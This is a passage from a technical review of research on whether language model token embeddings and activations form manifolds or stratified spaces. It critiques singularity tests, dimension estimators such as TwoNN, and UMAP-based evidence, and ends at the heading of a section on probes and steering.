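| Manifold rejections | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 |
| Fiber bundle rejections, smaller radii | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fiber bundle rejections, larger radii | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
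| Median dimension, smaller radii | 389 | 4,096 | 48 | 108 |
| Median dimension, larger radii | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The rejected tokens include whole words such as "laughable" and "Disney", fragments such as "aunder" and "rodu", and pieces of code. Robinson and colleagues say that those in GPT-2 can only begin a word, those in Pythia-6.9B are mostly fragments with little meaning of their own, and those in the other two models are a mixture. But in their own list for GPT-2, only 45 of the 68 entries are marked as word beginnings. Most tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary begin a word, so this share may not be unusual.

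### Could chance explain the rejections?

The researchers rejected a hypothesis when its p-value was below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of seeing at least as strong a change of slope if the hypothesis is true. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so about 50 should fall below this threshold even if every neighbourhood is regular. The researchers found 68 rejections for GPT-2, 33 for Llemma-7B (32 expected), 40 for Mistral-7B (32 expected) and 54 for Pythia-6.9B (50 expected), so only GPT-2 shows a clear excess.

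Robinson and colleagues write that their smallest reported p-values account for multiple testing, but they don't name a method. Those values match the smallest ones in their lists of rejected tokens, and the p-values in those lists look uncorrected. GPT-2's list has 29 entries between 0.0004 and 0.001 and 39 below 0.0004, where about 30 and 20 would be expected by chance. Two words each appear twice, so some entries may be separate slope changes for the same token.

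The Bonferroni correction, a standard safeguard, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To limit the risk of even one false alarm in GPT-2 to 5%, each token would need a p-value below about one in a million. If the listed values are uncorrected, applying this rule to each model leaves seven tokens:

- "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2
- "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma-7B
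- "CV" in Mistral-7B
- "psychotic" in Pythia-6.9B.

Only "Xan" also fails the fiber bundle test at this level. Before the correction, that test rejected 12 and 7 tokens in GPT-2, but chance alone could have produced up to 50 rejections in each case at the threshold used.

Seven tokens could still be enough, because a single true singularity shows that a space isn't a manifold. That depends on whether the tiny p-values are accurate. Each ball contains all the smaller ones, so the counts along a curve aren't independent, and a test that ignored this would produce p-values that are too small. A useful control would be to run the whole procedure on points sampled from a known manifold with a similar dimension and similarly uneven spacing, since any rejection there would be a false alarm.

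### Rising slopes on a flat sheet

Uneven density can look like a change of dimension. Suppose a flat sheet has 10 tokens per unit of area within distance 1 of some token, and 100 per unit of area further out. The ball of radius 1 contains about 31 tokens and the ball of radius 2 about 974. The count therefore grows 31-fold instead of fourfold, giving a slope of about 5 instead of 2.

The theorem allows the density to vary, but its formulas hold only for balls so small that the density inside is nearly constant. Tokens form tight groups, such as numbers, names or suffixes, with sparser regions between them, so a ball that contains hundreds of tokens could easily violate this condition.

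Edges can also make the slope rise. For a token at a distance of 1 from the straight edge of a large, evenly filled sheet, the slope is 2 until the ball reaches the edge. It then drops to about 1.64, because part of the growing ball extends beyond the sheet. As the ball becomes large compared with the distance to the edge, the covered area approaches a half-disc and the slope rises back toward 2, reaching 1.89 at a radius of 10.

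A wide ribbon is a fiber bundle and has such edges, so a rising slope doesn't strictly rule out a fiber bundle. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because its proof only limits how fast the count can grow at larger radii and doesn't show that the slope must keep falling.

### Short vectors near the origin

Robinson and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on p-values. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but their estimates vary enormously between tokens. In GPT-2, the middle half of the estimates at smaller radii ranges from 20 to 531. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee et al. (2025) used their own measure and also found that dimension varies between tokens. Tokens with low dimension often belonged to clusters of tokens with related meanings.

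*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) found a simpler explanation for the very high dimension estimates. Embedding tables contain a group of unusually short vectors near the origin, which Quemy calls a hub. If two ordinary tokens have vectors of length 4 at right angles, they are 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 apart, but a vector very close to the origin is only about 4 away from both. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore often the short vectors, all at almost the same distance.

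This makes the count jump. Suppose that between radii of 3.95 and 4.05, the ball around a token goes from containing one token to containing 300. The slope is then

log(300) / log(4.05/3.95) ≈ 228,

although nothing in the table has 228 dimensions.

Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the shortest 10% of the vectors.

| | Before | After |
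|---|---|---|
| Median dimension, smaller radii | 507 | 41 |
| Tokens above 300 dimensions, smaller radii | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension, larger radii | 46 | 57 |
| Tokens rejected by the test | 3 | 2 |

The medians differ from the published ones partly because Quemy used the code's default range of radii. Removing tokens with high estimates does not fully explain the fall from 507 to 41. In a separate measurement with a different estimator, the removed tokens had low dimensions, and the estimate fell for 93.5% of the remaining tokens. Rescaling all vectors to the same length, without removing any, had the same effect on the median.

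This undermines the argument from varying dimension, at least at small radii. Quemy also divided the tables of eleven models, including recent ones such as K3 and GLM-4.7, into regions of up to 800 tokens. Once the short vectors were removed, the typical region's dimension was within about 10% of its whole table's. There could still be differences between single tokens that regions of this size don't reveal, and removing the hub doesn't explain the variation that Robinson and colleagues found at larger radii.

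At a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about four rejections among 4,000 tokens, so the remaining three and two rejections are not evidence of singularities. Quemy treats them as genuine and leaves them unexplained.

Other researchers have accepted the original result and adjusted their assumptions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) replaces the single manifold for all tokens with the assumption that every sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings lies close to a manifold. Different regions could then have different dimensions, but this wouldn't account for a true singularity, where even the smallest neighbourhood doesn't look flat.

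### Words with several meanings

If singularities exist, ambiguous words are a natural place to look for them. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, proposed that word vectors lie on a pinched manifold. In their model, each meaning starts with its own point on a manifold, and the points that belong to the same word are then glued together. "Bank" starts with one point among words about money and another among words about rivers. Since the word has only one vector, the two regions must touch at that vector.

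This idea can be tested, because removing a pinch point splits its neighbourhood into two pieces, or more if the word has more meanings, while removing the centre of a small disc leaves the rest in one piece. Jakubowski and colleagues built a measure of ambiguity from persistent homology, a technique that tracks connected pieces and holes in a set of points as the scale changes. The measure correlated well with words' actual number of meanings. A simple method based on the same idea also produced competitive results on a standard task of telling word senses apart.

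Robinson and colleagues adopt this explanation for their own rejections. They note that "affect" and "monitor" can be nouns or verbs, that "aunder" can become "launder", which applies to clothes and to money, and that "wins" can become "winsome". These examples are weak evidence, because many common English words have several meanings and almost any fragment can be completed in several ways. The rejected tokens also include "Malaysian" and "Thankfully", which don't seem especially ambiguous. A proper test would use a dictionary to count the meanings of the rejected tokens and compare them with those of other tokens of similar frequency.

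The radii at which rejections occur also count against the ambiguity explanation. The researchers write that fiber bundle rejections are more common at larger radii, which they consider consistent with ambiguity. That is true for Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, but across all four models the test produced 13 rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B also have identical vocabularies, but no token appears on both of their lists of manifold rejections. For example, "monitor" has the same meanings for both models, yet only Mistral-7B's embedding of it failed the test. Robinson and colleagues conclude that each model's training affects its embedding table in a distinctive way. However, the lists would also have almost nothing in common if the rejections were false positives.

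### Can context remove a singularity?

Robinson and colleagues argue that context can't persistently resolve singularities that come from ambiguity, even though a reader has no trouble with "bank" in a sentence about rivers. Let *T* be the space of token embeddings and *T*ʷ the space of all sequences of *w* embeddings. Their argument uses the lemma that if *X* and *X* × *Y* are manifolds, then *Y* is a manifold.

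Let *X* be *T*ʷ⁻¹ and *Y* be *T*, so that *X* × *Y* is *T*ʷ. If *T* isn't a manifold, *T*ʷ⁻¹ and *T*ʷ can't both be manifolds. Adding one token to any context without singularities would therefore reintroduce them.

The lemma is false as stated. In the 1950s, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space", which is not a manifold even though its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The paper's proof fails because it treats the projection from *X* × *Y* to *Y* as a smooth map between manifolds, which assumes that *Y* is already a manifold.

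A smooth version repairs the lemma. Suppose *X* and *X* × *Y* are both smooth manifolds sitting in ordinary space without corners or cusps.

1. From any point (*x*, *y*) of the product, one can move in every direction that *X* allows while keeping *y* fixed.
2. The projection from *X* × *Y* to *X* therefore has a derivative of full rank everywhere.
3. By the implicit function theorem, the set of points that project to any one *x* is then a smooth manifold.
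4. That set is a copy of *Y*.

A singularity in *T* leads to one in *T*ʷ for every context length *w*, whereas the paper shows this only for every other one. The proof uses the map that replaces the first *w* − 1 tokens of a sequence with fixed ones and keeps the last, so its image is a copy of *T*. Applying this map twice has the same effect as applying it once, and by a standard theorem, a smooth map with this property sends a connected smooth manifold onto a smooth manifold. So if *T*ʷ were a smooth manifold, applying the theorem to each of its connected pieces would show that *T* is one too.

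If the dimension of *T* varies, so does the dimension of *T*², even without the smoothness assumption. For example, if *T* contains a one-dimensional strand and a two-dimensional sheet, then *T*² contains pieces with two, three and four dimensions.

However, *T*ʷ consists of token embeddings placed side by side, before any layer has combined them, so none of this concerns context in the usual sense. Robinson and colleagues point this out in a footnote. Attention could still move "bank" to one place in sentences about money and another in sentences about rivers.

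Later layers could also smooth out a singularity by discarding information. For example, the points (*t*², *t*³) form a curve with a cusp at the origin. A layer that kept only the second coordinate would turn the curve into a straight line without merging any of its points.

### From embeddings to outputs

Whether singularities reach the output is the subject of Robinson and colleagues' second theorem. Let *d* be the dimension of a smooth manifold *Z* that contains all the token embeddings, *ℓ* the number of dimensions of the embedding space, *w* the context length, and *m* the number of output tokens one collects. If

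*m* > 2*wd*/*ℓ* and *m* ≤ *w*,

then a "generic" transformer reproduces *T*ʷ in its output without merging or tearing anything. A crossing or a change of dimension in the input would then appear in the output too.

The first condition comes from counting dimensions. A curve in a plane may cross itself in a way that no small adjustment can undo, but in three dimensions a small adjustment separates the strands. In general, a shape with *k* dimensions fits into a space with more than 2*k* dimensions without crossing itself. Sequences of *w* tokens lie in a space with *wd* dimensions, and *m* output tokens provide *mℓ* measurements, so *mℓ* must be greater than 2*wd*.

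For Mistral-7B, *w* and *ℓ* are both 4,096, and the median dimension at smaller radii is 48. This gives 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 = 96, so 97 output tokens are enough.

| Model | Context length *w* | Tokens needed, smaller-radius *d* | Tokens needed, larger-radius *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,024 | 1,038 | 38 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 8,193 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 97 | 13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 217 | 11 |

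The theorem applies to all four models with the larger-radius dimensions, but not to GPT-2 or Llemma-7B with the smaller-radius ones, because these two models would then need more output tokens than their context length allows.

These calculations use the median dimension, but *Z* has to contain every token, so *d* must be at least as large as the highest local dimension. For Mistral-7B, using the upper quartile of 220 instead of the median would raise the requirement to only 441 tokens, still well below 4,096. Quemy's correction would make the theorem's requirement easier to meet, because a dimension of 41 for GPT-2 would lower it from 1,038 tokens to 110.

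The word "generic" is a bigger problem. The theorem builds on a result in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) for prompts made of a fixed prefix followed by a single token that varies. That result holds for a residual set of smooth functions, meaning an intersection of countably many open dense sets. Any smooth function is therefore arbitrarily close to one for which the result holds.

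This doesn't tell us whether it holds for an actual transformer, for three reasons.

- **Architecture:** the functions that a given architecture can compute are a tiny part of all smooth functions, and a residual set could miss every one of them. Similarly, almost every point in a plane lies off a given line, but that is no help to someone who has to stay on the line.
- **Training:** a trained model isn't an arbitrary choice even among those functions. A model that learned to treat "colour" and "color" identically would merge two inputs, which the theorem's conclusion forbids.
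- **Sampling:** in the proof, the model's continuous output becomes its next input. A real model picks one token and continues from that token's embedding, so a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a sudden jump.

The step from one varying token to a whole sequence is also weakly supported. Robinson and colleagues state that enlarging the dimension of *Z* is enough, but they don't prove it.

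### Are the answers less stable?

Even if the theorem applied to trained models, it wouldn't show that singular tokens make answers unstable. Instability means that small changes in the input cause large changes in the output, whereas the theorem is about whether the shape of the input survives. A network that returned its input unchanged would preserve every singularity, but small changes in its input would cause equally small changes in its output. A user also can't move a token slightly towards a singularity, because any change to a prompt replaces one fixed vector with another.

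Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts mean the same thing and only one contains a rejected token, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. They didn't measure this but suggest it for future experiments. On their conference poster, they write more cautiously that such tokens may cause instability, and they list glitch tokens, which make models malfunction, among the things this could explain.

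Later papers overstate how firmly the prediction is established. The theorem covers generic functions, not the layers of any particular model, and the experiments measured only embedding tables. Yet *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) says the work showed that prompts containing singular tokens yield "measurably less stable continuations". Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, says it showed that a model's layers preserve the singularities in the embeddings, and suggests that these singularities may contribute to hallucinations.

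The experiment on structured prompts comes closest to a measurement. Robinson, Dey and Kushner queried Llemma-7B with each of its 32,016 tokens separately and recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 response positions. They treated each resulting list of 90 numbers as a point and estimated the local dimension around it, as they had for the embeddings.

The dimensions estimated from the responses were similar to those of the embeddings at larger radii, typically around 10. Tokens with very few neighbours in the embedding table also had lower dimensions in the responses. This is good evidence that the local geometry of the table affects what the model writes after a single token. The experiment didn't test stability, because it didn't compare responses to equivalent prompts.

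The experiment also didn't clearly show the corners that the test uses to detect singularities. These corners were clear in the embeddings' plots of count against radius but not in the responses' plots, although the researchers calculated that the conditions of their theorem were met. They attribute the less precise estimates partly to random sampling of the responses. The result is therefore weak evidence against persistence.

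The prediction would be straightforward to test directly, using pairs of equivalent prompts that differ in a single word. Some pairs would include a rejected token, and others an ordinary token of similar frequency and length. If the prediction is right, the model's answers should differ more within the pairs with a rejected token. Only about a thousandth of the vocabulary is rejected, and perhaps half or more of those tokens are false alarms, so the experiment should begin with the few that have the smallest p-values.

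Following those tokens through the model would also help. *Curved Inference* (2025) objects that the original test covers only static embeddings, and that context may smooth out some irregular tokens while others cause sharp turns in the residual stream. Researchers would need to measure activations to tell these cases apart and to find pieces of different dimension in deeper layers.

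## Pieces of different dimension in deeper layers

Singularities in deeper layers follow from the assumption that each activation combines only a few features, so there is reason to expect them even without a statistical test like the one by Robinson and colleagues.

### Sparse features leave corners

Sparse autoencoders rest on the same assumption, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) sets out. Suppose there are *m* feature directions, at most *k* features are active at once, and their strengths are never negative. If we fix which *k* features may be active, the possible activations form a flat *k*-dimensional wedge, with one dimension for the strength of each feature. A different choice of features gives a different wedge. All possible activations therefore form a union of flat pieces, one for each of the

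*m*! / (*k*! (*m* − *k*)!)

ways to choose *k* features from *m*. *Learning Generative Prior with Latent Space Sparsity Constraints* (2021), which is about reconstructing signals, uses the same count for a network with sparse inputs. There, the network turns each flat piece into a curved one.

The smallest case is one active feature out of two. Let the directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every activation is then (*a*, 0) or (0, *b*), so the activations form two rays that meet at a right angle. The shape is straight away from the origin, but at the origin it has a corner at any magnification. One could still bend the two rays into a straight line without tearing them, so the shape is a manifold in the loosest sense, but not a smooth one. With a third feature, three rays meet at the origin, and bending cannot turn them into a line.

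With two active features out of three, the pieces are the sheets (*a*, *b*, 0), (*a*, 0, *c*) and (0, *b*, *c*), which fit together like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. Two sheets meet along each ray where only their shared feature is active, and all three meet at the origin. With four features and still two active, three sheets meet along each ray. In general, when *k* of *m* features are active, *m* − *k* + 1 pieces meet where one of the active features switches off. For 50 active features out of a million, that is 999,951 pieces.

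In superposition, a smooth, low-dimensional manifold normally cannot contain all of these rays. A smooth manifold has a single flat tangent space at the origin, which would have to contain the direction of every ray that starts there. The feature directions normally span the whole activation space, so the manifold would need as many dimensions as the activation space.

The strict versions of the two pictures therefore conflict. If activations are sparse sums of features that can be arbitrarily weak, they don't lie on one smooth manifold of low dimension. Replacing the straight rays with curves, as in Bhalla and colleagues' additive mixture of manifolds, doesn't generally remove the joins. Requiring active features to have a minimum strength would remove them, but it would also produce many separate manifolds instead of one, because each feature would jump from 0 to at least that minimum and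 leave a gap between the pieces.

### How the joins disappear from view

Packing more features than dimensions into a space can hide the joins between pieces. In the toy model's triangle, three directions lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. If two of the three features can be active at once, each pair fills a third of the plane, and together the pairs cover it seamlessly. They fill the plane only because the number of active features equals the number of dimensions, so pieces with 50 dimensions cannot fill a space with 4,096.

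Noise can also hide them. Suppose an activation has 100 entries, each with a random error of about 0.1. The error vector then has a length of about 0.1 × √100 = 1, so a feature with a strength of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from an absent one. Counting neighbours close to the corner will then mostly measure the noise.

A smooth-looking sample is poor evidence against joins, especially when many features are active. There are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million, so if all combinations were equally likely, a sample of 10,000 activations would almost certainly contain no two from the same piece. Real text reuses combinations, but even within one 50-dimensional piece, halving the distance between neighbours takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many points.

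Neither picture can be literally true of a language model. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite texts, and that a countable set of points has dimension zero. Claims about manifolds and singularities can therefore only be about how the activations look at some chosen scale.

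### What counts as a stratified space

A stratified space is made of manifold pieces, called strata, which may differ in dimension. The edge of each piece must consist of pieces with fewer dimensions. The corner of a room is a stratified space made of three sheets, three rays and one point.

Showing that activations form a stratified space with singularities requires evidence that pieces of different dimension exist and that they touch. Varying dimension alone is also compatible with separate manifolds that never meet. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses "stratification" in an unrelated sense, to mean an ordering of directions by how close they are to the direction of the predicted token.

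### Five pieces by design

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for strata in last-layer activations. They combined 500 texts from each of six collections, including film reviews, tweets and news, and trained a small mixture-of-experts model on the activations. Each of its seven experts rebuilt activations from a dictionary of 32 directions, but the maximum number of directions an expert could use varied from 8 to 32 in steps of 4. A gate learned which experts to use for each activation. They then counted how many principal components were needed to capture 75% of the variance in each stratum.

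| Stratum | RoBERTa | Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

These numbers differ a lot, but the researchers fixed the number of strata at five in advance. Cutting one smooth, unevenly stretched cloud into five parts would also give five different numbers. Texts from similar sources tended to share a stratum, which shows that the activations cluster by type of text, but not that the clusters touch.

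The experts' limits provide a second measure of complexity, which disagrees with the first. The average limit of the experts used for RoBERTa's strata ranged only from 19.5 to 20.7, close to the 20 that a gate using all seven experts equally would give. In Llama, the two-dimensional stratum had an average limit of 18.4, while a four-dimensional one had 11.7. These results are consistent with a stratified space, but the study hardly tests whether the space is stratified.

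### Dimension in a game

*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* applies Robinson and colleagues' neighbour counts to a transformer that plays a game in which it must collect two coins in a room while avoiding moving spotlights. The researchers recorded about 4,500 images from 250 runs and studied the activations in the first of the network's two transformer blocks. They estimated the dimension around each activation from the radii at which a ball centred on it contained between 50 and 90 others.

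The estimates formed four groups, at 6–8, 9–10, 11–13 and 14–21 dimensions. Images with more spotlights tended to have higher dimension. In the two runs that the researchers traced step by step, dimension also rose around the time the agent collected a coin. The estimates depended on the method used, and counting neighbours within a fixed range of radii, from 40 to 60, gave values of up to 45.

The more specific evidence for joins comes from plots of neighbour counts around eight activations. In four of the plots, the slope fell and then rose again, which neither a manifold nor a fiber bundle should produce under the test's assumptions. But denser regions further away can have the same effect, as they can in an embedding table. The link with spotlights is also weak evidence about the network, because images with several moving spotlights can vary in more ways before any layer processes them.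 Repeating the measurement on the raw images and on a network with random weights would show how much training contributes.

The paper also proves that a stratified space can produce any neighbour-count curve that, on logarithmic axes, is made of straight segments with whole-number slopes. The hypothesis can therefore explain the observed curves, but almost no such curve could count against it.

### Local dimension in language model activations

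The most direct measurements in a language model use TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on an evenly filled line, but only 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. The estimated dimension is 1 divided by the average logarithm of this ratio.

*Less is More* (2025) estimates dimension locally. The researchers sampled 60,000 activations from the last layer of RoBERTa-base, which has 768 dimensions, and applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each one. For a collection of dialogues, the median estimate was about 7, and the middle half ranged from about 5.5 to 8.

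Some of this spread is sampling error. An estimate of 7 from 128 points has a standard error of roughly 7/√128 ≈ 0.6, so chance alone would put the middle half of the estimates between about 6.6 and 7.4. The observed range is three times as wide, which suggests that something varies between regions. It could be dimension or density, which can also affect the estimate because TwoNN assumes that the points around each activation are evenly spread.

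The researchers also found that the estimates varied more in smaller neighbourhoods, and took this as a sign of complex local structure. But sampling error doubles when the number of neighbours falls to a quarter, so we would expect more variation even on a perfect manifold.

### Clouds of the same word

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that the number of different words in a sample strongly affects estimates of dimension. In Qwen3-8B, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 contexts per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

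Activations for the same word form a cloud. The researchers took 10,000 activations at a time, always at the last token of a passage, and varied how many different nouns they covered. To estimate dimension, they compared the distances from an activation to two of its neighbours, for example the 64th and the 128th nearest.

- With 25 nouns, there are 400 activations per noun. All 128 neighbours can belong to the same noun, so the estimate describes how one word varies with context.
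- With 250 nouns, there are only 40 activations per noun. At least 89 of the 128 neighbours must belong to other nouns, so the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

For *N* activations and *k* neighbours, the change should begin when the sample contains *N*/*k* different words, which is about 78 here. It appeared where predicted in all eight models tested, which had 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B's early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's neighbours came from the same word as the activation itself, provided the sample contained enough activations of that word. In the last layers, this share fell to 20–40% for the samples with the largest number of different nouns.

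This complicates any search for singularities in deeper layers. Once a ball grows beyond one word's cloud, its slope reflects a different structure, so the slope can change even if the clouds never touch and each is smooth. A test like Robinson and colleagues' would have to distinguish such changes from real joins.

### The case for a smooth manifold

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) defends the opposite view, with the central hypothesis that all of a layer's possible activations lie on one smooth, compact, connected manifold of low dimension. As stated, the hypothesis includes the token embeddings, but elsewhere Mabrok accepts Robinson and colleagues' result and limits the claim to layer 1 onward, arguing that the transformer's processing creates the manifold.

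The evidence consists mainly of three measurements on six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 activations per layer.

TwoNN estimates of the activations' dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers, although the models' activation spaces have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. This is evidence that the activations have low dimension, but not that they form a smooth shape, because TwoNN gives a number for any set of points. Schulte and Rügamer show with artificial data that such estimates are too low in high dimensions, and that the error grows with dimension. The six models' estimates may therefore be similar partly because their sample sizes were equal.

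Small neighbourhoods were almost flat, with only about 0.001% of their variance outside the main local directions. A gently curved manifold would produce this result, but so would the three sheets in the corner of a room. Those sheets are perfectly flat except where they join, and a typical neighbourhood doesn't include a join.

Mabrok derives from the framework that the share of activations whose top two logits differ by less than *ε* should be proportional to *ε* when *ε* is small. On logarithmic axes, the measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12, close to the predicted 1. However, any quantity that is about as likely to be near 0.01 as near 0.02 would also give a slope close to 1, whether or not the activations lie on a manifold.

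Smoothness and connectedness thus remain assumptions. Mabrok says they could fail at some points, such as where one attention head takes over from another or where context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, but he expects these points to make up a negligible share of the manifold. Under sparse superposition, the share would not be negligible if the number of active features varies, because every token with fewer than the maximum number lies where pieces meet.

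Mabrok also proposes that if the estimated dimension changes significantly with neighbourhood size, the activations don't lie on a single well-defined manifold. By this test, Osman and colleagues' results are evidence against the single-manifold hypothesis. But the test is too strict, since noise and uneven sampling can change the estimate even for data sampled from a manifold. The evidence is weak both for one smooth manifold and for singularities in the activations.

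A local assumption, like the one in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, is easier to defend and allows a stratified family of surfaces. In the paper's experiments, training gradients concentrated in directions fitted to the activations. This supports preferred local directions but doesn't test the smoothness assumption. The theorems also require a positive reach, which rules out the places where surfaces join.

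### One number for a line and a cloud

Many studies summarise a layer with a single dimension. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), for example, gives one TwoNN value per layer, based on samples of 10,000 text sequences. The values peak in the middle layers of every model tested.

A single dimension estimate can fail to match the dimension of any part of the data. Suppose some activations lie on a line and the rest fill a ten-dimensional cloud far away. The average logarithm of the distance ratio is 1 on the line and 0.1 in the cloud. If half of the points are on the line, the overall average is 0.55, and TwoNN gives a dimension of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8.

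| Share of points on the line | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN for all points together | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Average of the true local dimensions | 9.9 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

None of these values is the dimension of either piece, and they change with the share of points on the line even though the two shapes stay the same. TwoNN gives the harmonic mean of the dimensions, which depends mostly on the low-dimensional piece. Quemy found the same relation between an embedding table and its regions, but those regions had similar dimensions, so the average was informative.

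Principal components have a different weakness, which is that the number needed depends on how long the line is relative to the cloud. Suppose half of the points lie on the line, both pieces are centred on the origin, and the line is at right angles to the cloud. If the line's spread equals the cloud's spread in each direction, nine components are needed to capture 75% of the variance. If the line is six times as long, one component is enough.

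### Why estimates rise between layers

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more fundamental objection to dimension estimates. They prove that a layer can't increase the true dimension of the data if it is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. This holds even if the data form several manifolds, and nearly all neural network layers are Lipschitz. Yet the usual estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that these estimates don't track the true dimension at all.

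The proof concerns infinitely small neighbourhoods, but estimates use neighbourhoods of finite size. A ribbon 0.01 wide looks one-dimensional if its points are typically 1 apart. If a layer makes the ribbon 10,000 times wider, the estimate rises to 2. The rise reflects a real change in the ribbon's width, but the ribbon already had two dimensions.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover activations at a single position, which is what the researchers measured. If every prompt ends in the same word, the last token's embedding starts as the same single point each time. Attention then brings in information from the rest of the prompt, and the activations spread out. So the dimension at that position can increase, even if the dimension of all positions taken together can't.

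The experiments help explain what drives the estimates. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two distances grow from 1 and 1.2 to 6 and 6.2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.03. If this happened at every point, TwoNN's estimate would rise from about 5 to about 30. The width of the residual stream can't be the cause, since it is 4,096 in every layer of all three models, and the average cosine between activations hardly changed either. The estimates closely followed an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components, so a rising estimate may mostly mean that activations are spreading over more directions.

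### Maps that always show a surface

UMAP and t-SNE plot high-dimensional points in two dimensions. *UMAP* (2018) starts from a manifold that "we assume the data lies on" and rescales distances around each point so that the data seem evenly spread. The method then places the points in a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. It does not check whether the manifold exists.

In the example of the line and the cloud, UMAP would give every point two coordinates. The cloud would appear as a flat patch, although no flat picture can preserve its distances. For example, 11 points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. *The Information Geometry of UMAP* (2023) describes points near a five-dimensional manifold that UMAP drew as something like a curve.

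Clusters in these maps can also be misleading. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE showed two clear groups although all distances in the data were nearly equal. Rerunning the method may not reveal the problem, since *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that maps can be extremely stable while fitting noise. According to *The Theory behind UMAP?* (2026), the original UMAP paper contains no formal theorem that the method preserves a manifold's topology.

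Mabrok uses UMAP plots as visual support. In these plots, diffuse clouds in early layers become separate clusters by the last layer. The clusters alone are weak evidence. Confident predictions appear inside the clusters and uncertain ones between them, which is more informative because the confidence values don't come from UMAP.

### Paths through a corner

Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays within a shape, and it doesn't require a smooth manifold. On the two rays from the first example, which meet at a corner, the points (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 5 apart in a straight line and 7 apart along the rays.

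Methods that need a direction of travel are hard to apply at singularities. Where three rays meet, a path arriving along one can continue along either of the others, so no direction counts as straight ahead. That point has no single tangent space, and curvature isn't defined there. Separate pieces have no path between them.

The usual method of estimating these distances links each activation to its nearest neighbours and adds up the steps along the shortest route, but it can link points that are far apart along the manifold. Suppose a curve forms a hairpin with two arms 0.5 apart, each 50 long, and the sampled points along each arm are 1 apart. The method will link the arms directly, so the two tips will seem to be 0.5 apart instead of about 100. Such false links can occur even on a smooth manifold, and they would make separate pieces appear connected.

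### Uses that don't need a manifold

Dimension estimates work best for comparing activations under identical conditions, which is how *Less is More* uses them. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on dialogues lowered the average local dimension for dialogues by 1.19 standard deviations, but changed it by only about 0.1 for Wikipedia and Reddit texts. In small transformers learning addition modulo 197, the average fell at about the time the models began to solve problems outside their training set, and stayed mostly flat in the runs that failed to generalise. These findings don't depend on whether the activations form a manifold, or on whether 7 is the right dimension.

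Comparisons between different kinds of text should use the same number of distinct words and the same number of contexts per word, or at least check how many neighbours belong to the same word. Osman and colleagues found that the peak in the middle layers appeared both within words and between them, so it is probably not an effect of vocabulary. A second, late peak, which they consider an artefact, appeared only when the neighbourhoods began to include other words.

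It also helps to report the whole distribution of local estimates at several neighbourhood sizes, instead of one average. Maps are still useful for suggesting groups, as long as the researcher then checks them using distances in the full activation space. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), people commonly interpret the distances between clusters even when the method doesn't preserve them.

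A proper test for joins would compare real activations with two artificial sets, one made from sparse sums of features and the other sampled from a smooth surface. Both would need the same sample size, noise level and word clouds as the real activations. If neighbour counts can't distinguish the two artificial sets, they can't show whether sparse sums or a smooth surface better fits the real activations.

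## Probes, steering and causal tests when the geometry is wrong

Nobody knows whether a layer's activations form a smooth manifold, a stratified space or neither. Many methods work without an answer because they make much weaker assumptions about the geometry. When those assumptions are false, the methods fail in different ways.

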